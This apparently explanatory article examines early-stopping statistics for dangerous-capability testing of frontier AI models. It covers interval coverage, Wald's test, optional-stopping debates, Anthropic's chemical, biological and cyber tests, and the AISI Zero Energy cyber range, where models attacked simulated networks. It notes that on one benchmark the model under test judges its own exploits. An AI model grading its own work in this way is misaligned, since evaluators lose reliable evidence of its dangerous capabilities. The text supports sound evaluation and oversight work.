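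Pilditch also replayed each cell in 15 random orders. For the pass/fail and continuous cells, the interval at the stopping point contained the full-run score in all 90 replays. But the full-run score is an estimate, so the replays do not measure how often the intervals contain the model's true success rate.

### Why nominal 94% intervals covered 80%

A separate simulation used known true rates and no early stopping. Each simulated test had 20, 50 or 100 questions with ten repeats. For true averages between 10% and 90%, the 94% intervals from optstop's pass/fail model contained the true average only about 80% of the time. An alternative model did no better. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to small samples, differences between questions, and the indirect way the model estimates the population average.

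A more specific cause fits the numbers closely. The interval is for the model's average success rate on the questions it attempted, but the simulation tests it against the average for the whole population of questions. In the simulated data, differences between questions add exactly as much variance to the score as randomness between repeats. An interval that allows only for that randomness leaves out half the variance, so it should contain the population average 82% of the time. It should also be 7.1 points wide on average, and the simulated intervals averaged 7.0.

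Testing more questions would narrow such an interval without improving its coverage. Adding repeats would worsen the coverage, which by the same calculation would fall to about 60% with 40 repeats per question. The interval therefore suits a verdict on one fixed set of questions, but not on a wider ability.

### The untested safeguard for rare successes

None of the nine cells triggered the safeguard for low scores, because even the weakest model passed about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on synthetic pass/fail data with 2,000 planned trials. In the condition with a nominal success rate of 1%, the actual rate was 0.65%.

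| Width multiplier | Trials before stopping | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safeguard) | 120 | 2.7% |
| 5 (the default) | 910 | 0.8% |
| 10 or 50 | 1,590–1,920 | slightly more accurate |

The safeguard worked, but in this test it applied to any estimate below 10%, and the default threshold is 1%. Without the safeguard, the estimate after 120 trials was 2.7%. If optstop compares that estimate with the default threshold, the safeguard would not switch on and the test would end there. An evaluator concerned about rare successes should raise the threshold and check the result on synthetic data before relying on it.

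The evidence for the stabilisation rule has a similar gap. At its default settings, the rule would not have stopped any of the nine runs. In a separate test on synthetic data, it stopped every run and saved 75% to 81%, but only after Pilditch loosened its slope limit by a factor of 100.

### A precise estimate and a safe verdict

The number of trials needed for a precise estimate depends on how variable the results are, while the number needed for a verdict depends mainly on how far the model's score is from the threshold. The table compares the number of trials Wald's test needs, using the limits from the five-benchmark design and equal weights, to the approximate number of independent trials needed for a 97% interval 5 points wide.

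| True success rate | Trials to a verdict | Trials to a 5-point interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 680 |
| 0.2 (floor rate) | 68 | 1,200 |
| 0.293 | 144 | 1,600 |
| 0.4 (concern rate) | 44 | 1,800 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 1,800 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 680 |

Reaching a verdict takes the most trials when the model's success rate is between the floor and concern rates, but reaching a precise estimate takes the most when the success rate is 50%, even if that is far above the line. A rule that stops only when the estimate is precise enough can require more than 100 times as many trials as are needed to decide whether the model crosses the line.

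GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's simulated network show the same difference. Five successes would have been enough for a verdict at the usual rates, but after all 12, the 97% interval is still 24 points wide. This assumes a flat prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely at the start. Narrowing the interval to 5 points would take 68 successes in a row.

An evaluator can turn a precision rule into a verdict rule by making the target width smaller than the gap between the floor and concern rates. If those rates are 0.2 and 0.4, an interval narrower than 20 points cannot contain both, so it rules out at least one. The verdict is then as reliable as the interval, provided the interval's coverage still holds when the test stops. This gives up much of the saving from clear-cut results, because the evaluator must keep testing even a model with a very high success rate until its interval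 is narrow.

### Does the stopping rule matter?

Pilditch justifies optstop with the stopping rule principle, which holds that the reason for stopping does not change what the data show. Suppose a model passes four of eight trials and fails the last. One evaluator planned to run eight trials, and another planned to stop at the fourth failure. The probability of this exact sequence is the same function of the success rate under both plans, so a Bayesian who starts with the same prior will reach the same conclusion.

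For a floor rate of 0.2, the p-value is 5.6% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second, so only the second evaluator can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Defenders of the principle find it absurd that an evaluator's private intentions should affect the evidence.

Frequentists reply that an error rate describes a procedure, and the stopping rule is part of the procedure. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) explains that a 95% confidence level is the share of intervals that would contain the true value over many experiments, not the probability that one particular interval contains it. Ordinary 95% credible intervals have the same weakness as repeated p-values. If the evaluator keeps testing until an interval excludes the floor rate, the false-alarm rate is 100%, even though every calculation is correct.

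A Bayesian can answer that the conclusions are right on average over the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, tested this by simulation. They stopped each experiment when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the stated odds matched how often each hypothesis was true. The odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size, and much further off with early stopping, when they fixed the true effect at one plausible value.

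The average over the prior is therefore reassuring only to someone who believes the prior. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who used a standard prior for a coin's bias whether they would accept a bet that the prior made favourable, and most refused. By default, optstop's task-level prior centres on a 50% success rate and puts about 95% of its probability between 5% and 95%. Few evaluators would believe that about a rare and dangerous capability. Pilditch also notes that the principle does not strictly apply to the question-level intervals, because their prior changes with the data. The defence for those intervals is that the prior's influence fades as repeats accumulate.

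Stopping once an interval is narrow enough is much safer than stopping once it excludes the floor, because width does not directly favour either verdict. But intervals are narrower near 0% and 100%, so an early run of fails can end a test while the estimate is too low, the risk that optstop's safeguard addresses.

Precision rules can also have frequentist guarantees. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) describes a rule that stops when a confidence interval lies within a set distance of the estimated rate. Using a high enough confidence level at each stage guarantees the coverage of the final result. Hsu and Shekhar's confidence sequences also keep their coverage when an evaluator stops once the interval is narrow enough.

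When each hypothesis specifies one exact rate, the likelihood ratio in Wald's test is also the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the prior odds. The test's limit on false alarms therefore applies to the Bayes factor too. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves a similar guarantee for some null hypotheses that contain many possible distributions. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) shows that an ordinary credible interval can exclude the null value before the Bayes factor reaches 1/α, so a rule based on the interval and a rule based on the Bayes factor can stop at different times.

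The frequentist guarantee is more useful for a capability battery, because a safety policy has to work whatever the tested model's true success rate, and because the developer and the regulator may not share a prior. An evaluator could keep optstop's hierarchical model and stop on a Bayes factor instead, but would still have to check the false-alarm rate by simulation, because the null hypothesis would include an unknown amount of variation between questions.

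### Why the savings do not carry over to a family-wise test

Suppose an evaluator used optstop's intervals for the five-benchmark battery and declared a capability present whenever the whole 97% interval lay above the floor rate. For a model exactly at the floor, the intended chance of a false alarm would be 1.5% per benchmark. If the intervals left out half the variance, as in Pilditch's simulation, the chance would be about 6%, even with a single look. With five independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 28% rather than the intended 7%.

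Using 99% intervals would account for the number of benchmarks and require about 41% more trials, but it would not add the missing variance. The IBM framework would need its own correction for the number of benchmarks, because Pocock's critical values cover only repeated looks at one result.

The reported savings are also measured against test sizes that weren't chosen to meet an error limit. IBM's baseline is every question in the datasets, and optstop's is ten repeats of each question. The right baseline for a family-wise test is the smallest fixed-size test with the same limits on false alarms and misses. Against that baseline, stopping each test separately saves about half of the trials in the five-benchmark design when all the capabilities are absent, and it saved 60% in Bartroff and Song's simulation.

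Shadow mode could provide the data for such a comparison on real benchmarks, but it would take many runs. Nine runs without a wrong verdict would rule out only error rates above 28%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent runs without a wrong verdict, on models whose true capabilities the evaluator already knows.

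## The batteries run on frontier models in 2026

The five-benchmark design assumed that every trial was a pass or a fail, that the evaluator fixed two rates in advance, and that the scores determined the verdict. Two evaluations from late 2026, one by a developer and one by a government institute, only partly met these assumptions.

### Anthropic's chemical, biological and cyber tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background produce a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. For cyberattacks, a Tier 1 model helps human attackers use known techniques, and a Tier 2 model runs whole operations alone and develops new attacks.

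The table lists the automated tests. For the chemical and biological ones, Anthropic sets a score that it considers notable.

| Test | Tasks and trials | Notable score | Result | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks (CB-1) | 2 tasks | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | none in the text |
| Virology questions with images (CB-1) | number not stated | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 | 95% interval |
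| Evading DNA-order screening (CB-1) | 10 pathogens, 5 criteria | all criteria for all 10 | all criteria for 1 | 95% interval |
| RNA sequence design (CB-2) | 1 task, 8 attempts | above the 75th percentile of 57 people | exceeded | spread of the runs |
| Virus-shell prediction (CB-2) | 1,000 sequences, 8 attempts in each of 5 conditions | above a standard protein model | exceeded | spread of the runs |
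| ExploitBench | 41 browser-engine flaws, 5 trials each in 2 set-ups | none | 222 full exploits in 410 runs | none in the text |
| OSS-Fuzz | about 830 entry points in open-source software | none | top score on 17 | none in the text |
| Firefox 147 | 50 crash categories, 5 trials each | none | 245 full exploits in 250 runs | none in the text |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, with 2-hour and 6-hour limits | none | more exploits than Mythos 5 | none in the text |

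Each notable score is a single threshold, but a sequential test needs two rates with a gap between them. If a model's true score were exactly at the threshold, the test could run indefinitely. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.01 above the threshold on the first virology task, but without a margin of error, nobody can tell from that score whether its true average is also above the threshold.

The gap is wide on the virology questions. Suppose each answer is right or wrong, and the evaluator sets the floor rate at 0.221 and the concern rate at 0.4. With the limits of the five-benchmark design and equal weights, a model that scores 0.58 would trigger an alarm after about 20 questions.

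### How Anthropic got from scores to verdicts

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed CB-1, had not crossed CB-2, and belonged in the lower cyber tier. No fixed rule connects these conclusions to the scores.

The model scored above the threshold on two of the three CB-1 tests and far below it on the DNA-screening test. But Anthropic had already treated weaker models as having CB-1 capabilities, so it applied the corresponding safeguards to this model too. Probably no result on these three tests would have changed that decision.

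Mythos 5.1 exceeded the notable score on both automated tests for CB-2, but Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold. The company regards a high score on these tests as necessary for the capability but not sufficient. It gave more weight to experts' observations that the model rarely had new ideas, sometimes misreported earlier research, and drew up plans that ignored stated limits on staff and laboratory space. A sequential test would probably have raised an alarm on both benchmarks, and both alarms would have been correct, but the verdict on CB-2 would have been the same.

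The cyber tiers are not tied to scores. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 because it had not yet seen the model develop novel attacks, but said the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

This reliance on judgement is deliberate. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has put less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the resulting assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks most decisions are good. He agrees that Mythos 5.2, the version Anthropic released in November, has not crossed CB-2, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have crossed it.

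### What a stopping rule could govern

A stopping rule needs outcomes that arrive one at a time and have a fixed scoring standard. Expert red teaming, in which specialists try to plan a catastrophe with the model's help, doesn't produce such outcomes. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts compared the model's help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. An evaluator would learn more by finding out why the third expert got nothing useful than by recruiting experts until the average score stabilized.

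Human trials can use sequential designs, as in medicine, but the exercises here are poorly suited to them. Anthropic's partner Frontier Design Group gave five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists. When all the teams work at the same time, there are no later sessions to cancel.

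Mowshowitz quotes a similar exercise for Mythos 5.2, in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model. The 95% interval for that proportion is 54% to 96%. More participants would narrow the interval, but the proportion would still measure only their opinions.

The cyber tests are better suited to early stopping. If hard cyber tasks have a floor rate of 0.1 and a concern rate of 0.5, with the same limits of +4.61 and −6.21, a success adds 1.61 to the log-likelihood ratio and a failure subtracts 0.59. Three successes in a row raise the alarm, and eleven failures in a row clear the model.

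On the Firefox test, where Mythos 5.1 succeeded 98% of the time, the evaluator would usually stop after three trials instead of 250. The trials must come from different crash categories, because five attempts at the same category are repeats. Trials from different categories may not be independent either, because the model receives crashes from all 50 categories and selects which to develop, so attempts with different starting points can end in the same flaw.

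The scoring also has to be reliable, because α and β do not cover a grader's mistakes. Fixed programs check every result on ExploitBench, but on ExploitGym the model under evaluation also judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

### The Zero Energy range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from its hardest range so far. The institute built the range in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre and switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests.

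| Model | Successes | Alarm at the illustrative rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | after the 3rd attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | after the 3rd attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | never |

EconoTimes reports that an infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. Counting that attempt as a failure or leaving it out would not change the sequential test's result, because the alarm would have come nine attempts earlier.

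The quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The AI Security Institute put the median cost at $168, so stopping after three successes would have saved roughly $1,500.

The last nine attempts improved the estimate. If the sample size is treated as fixed, three successes out of three support a success rate above 37% with 95% confidence, and twelve out of twelve support one above 78%. Whether that improvement matters depends on who uses the result. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), and that advice would be the same at a success rate of 40% or 80%.

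More attempts could not have removed the main doubts about the result. The network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Both conditions made every attempt easier than an attack on a well-defended company, so an average over 1,200 attempts would be just as inflated as one over 12.

Earlier results on easier ranges were less clear-cut, and for some of them the institute's ten attempts would not have been enough for a sequential test to reach a verdict. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10.

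At the illustrative rates, six successes in ten attempts raise an alarm in any order. Three successes in ten raise one only if they come in the first three attempts, which is one of 120 possible orders. Otherwise the test is still undecided after ten attempts. If the true success rate is 30%, the test takes about 30 attempts on average to reach a verdict.

### Ending a campaign and cutting an attempt short

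All the stopping rules in the earlier sections end a campaign, which limits how many attempts the model gets without cutting any attempt short. A limit on the time, tokens or steps in each attempt changes the success rate that the evaluator is measuring.

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours 18 minutes, so it would have failed all twelve attempts if the institute had ended each one at five hours. Wald's test would have declared the capability absent after the eleventh failure, with a nominal chance of a miss of at most 0.2%. In a narrow sense the error limit would have held, because the model's success rate within five hours was low. But a reader who saw only "absent" would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the capability, when it succeeds every time if it has long enough.

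A model can also stop too early by itself. On ExploitBench, Anthropic tested two set-ups, each with a limit of 300 turns per attempt. In one, the model could finish at any time. In the other, a program prompted it to keep trying if it stopped before the limit without a full exploit. This prompting raised the average number of capability flags, which mark stages of an attack, by 7%, from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16.

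The evaluator should count attempts that run out of time as failures and state the time limit next to p0 and p1, for example "a 50% success rate within 24 hours". Successful attempts end when the model reaches its goal, while many failures last until the limit, so discarding the attempts that run out of time would remove mostly failures and make the measured success rate too high.

If the model does not know its time limit, the evaluator can set a long one and record when each success happens. Attempts with a six-hour limit then also give the success rate at two hours. A model that knows its limit may pace itself, so the evaluator needs separate attempts for each limit.

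An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between many short attempts and a few long ones. A few long attempts are better for a hard task that a model can complete only after hours of work. Three full attempts would have been enough to raise the alarm on GPT-6.2 Astra, while five-hour attempts would not have raised it however many were run.

### What a series of failures can rule out

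Eleven failures in a row clear a model at the illustrative rates, but they are consistent with a success rate of up to 24% at 95% confidence. To rule out a success rate p at that confidence, the evaluator needs n failures in a row such that (1 − p)ⁿ is below 5%. For p = 1%, that takes 299 failures.

| Failures in a row | Success rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
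|---|---|---|
| 11 | above 24% | almost 100% |
| 29 | above 10% | almost 100% |
| 59 | above 5% | 99% |
| 299 | above 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% | 10% |

The last column matters because an attacker can often try again. After 299 attempts without a success, the evaluator still can't rule out that the model would probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. At $168 each, 299 attempts on a range like Zero Energy would cost about $50,000, and probably more, because failed attempts tend to run until the limit.

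In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, the model has to find a flaw in fully patched software and turn it into an attack. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, close to Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Opus 5 (79.4%). The top score, for taking control of what the program does next, was much rarer. Mythos 5.1 got it on 17 of about 830 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4.

If finding a crash counts as success, the sequential test raises an alarm on Mythos 5.1 after four or five trials. If only the top score counts, the first eleven targets produce no success about 80% of the time, and the test clears the model. That result is correct by the test's own definition, because the model's 2% success rate is below the floor rate of 10%. But 17 working attacks on widely used software show that the model has some capability.

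Even a random sample of 299 of the 830 targets would have about a one in six chance of missing all four on which Opus 5 succeeded.

For dangers of this kind, the evaluator has to set both rates much lower. With a floor of 0.1% and a concern rate of 1%, clearing a model takes at least 687 trials, even if it fails every one. Partial progress can give a warning in fewer trials. The five grades on OSS-Fuzz and the 16 flags on ExploitBench show how far a model got, and often reaching the last stage before a full attack is a warning even if the model has never completed one. Estimating a success rate from partial progress requires assumptions about the final step, so partial progress is better evidence for further testing than for a verdict of "absent".

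### Saturated benchmarks

Early stopping saves the most trials on a saturated benchmark, where models score close to the maximum. Three trials are enough, but the evaluator could have predicted the result without running any.

Saturation also hides differences between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of short cyber challenges. Astra averaged 100% success both on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, while Sol averaged 94% and 85%. At the illustrative rates, a sequential test would quickly raise an alarm on both models in both categories. On Zero Energy, however, one of the two models succeeded in every completed attempt and the other in none.

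Epoch AI describes the same problem in comparisons of GPT-5.5 with the April version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but the first benchmarks were too close to saturation to show the gap. It appeared on newer benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. With a floor of 0.1 and a concern rate of 0.5, the result on the old version is a clear "present", but the score on the new version falls in the indifference zone between the two rates. An evaluator who refreshes the questions therefore has to set both rates again.

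Anthropic deals with saturation case by case. It dropped the CyberGym benchmark from the Mythos 5.1 evaluations because it was saturated. It also did not run its older automated tests of AI research, because recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them. In a test of influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

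That last decision is a problem for any stopping rule. Anthropic may well be right that the test measures too little, but if a company can set aside an alarm afterwards, the 5% limit on false alarms is no longer meaningful. An evaluator who doubts a benchmark should remove it from the battery before the first trial, or decide in advance that an alarm on it will only lead to further tests.

### When the threshold itself is in dispute

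A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it produces working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it devises new attack strategies and carries them out from start to finish against hardened targets. The definition doesn't specify how many systems are "many", how strong a defence counts as hardened, or how often the model has to succeed.

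Evaluators can therefore agree on what a model did but disagree about which level it reached. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. After strong preliminary results in August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Whether Astra is Critical depends on which targets count as hardened, so running more trials of either organization's tests would not settle the question.

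Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. The tests may change more slowly than the models. MCNAIR, an external reviewer of the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, believes that Anthropic's newest automated test for that threshold dates from May 2026.

A sequential test requires the evaluator to write down p0, p1 and the permitted error rates before seeing any results, though it can't settle what the threshold should be. Writing these down would answer Mowshowitz's question about what number would have triggered the threshold. For a company that has to justify a release to a regulator, this commitment may be more useful than the trials saved by stopping early. It would work only for the parts of a threshold that a benchmark can measure, and Anthropic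 considers those parts insufficient for CB-2.

### The case for running everything

Stopping early often saves little compared with what is at stake. Nine attempts on Zero Energy cost about as much as a good laptop, while a wrong decision about GPT-6.2 Astra could have exposed real networks to attack. Three attempts run in sequence also take at least 16 hours at Astra's best speed, while twelve run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one.

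Complete runs also allow comparisons between models that receive the same verdict. On the Firefox test, the success rates were 98.0% for Mythos 5.1, 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5. A sequential test with a concern rate of 0.5 would usually return "present" for all three. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two Mythos models requires about 100 independent trials per model.

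Scores from tests stopped early are also misleading if taken at face value. A model with a true success rate of 60% has a 22% chance of passing its first three trials, and the evaluator would then stop and record a score of 100%. Anyone who plotted such scores to see how fast models were improving would get the wrong trend.

Complete data remain useful when evaluators change their measures. Anthropic used to report results on the RNA design test using each attempt's best sequence and the model's predictions across the whole test set. It later found that the median design and the predictions for the top 5% of sequences distinguished recent models better. Stopping the test as soon as the old measures gave a clear result might have left too few attempts for the new ones.

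These arguments apply most strongly to the final version of a model. Anthropic also tests several snapshots during training, and running the full battery on each multiplies the amount of testing. For snapshots, the evaluator mainly needs to know whether anything has changed enough to require attention, and a short sequential test on each benchmark can show that. The error limits would have to cover the snapshots as well as the benchmarks. Five benchmarks and four snapshots give 20 chances of a false alarm, and splitting the 5% allowance among them raises the upper limit from 4.61 to 5.99. At the illustrative rates, reaching that limit takes four successes in a row instead of three.
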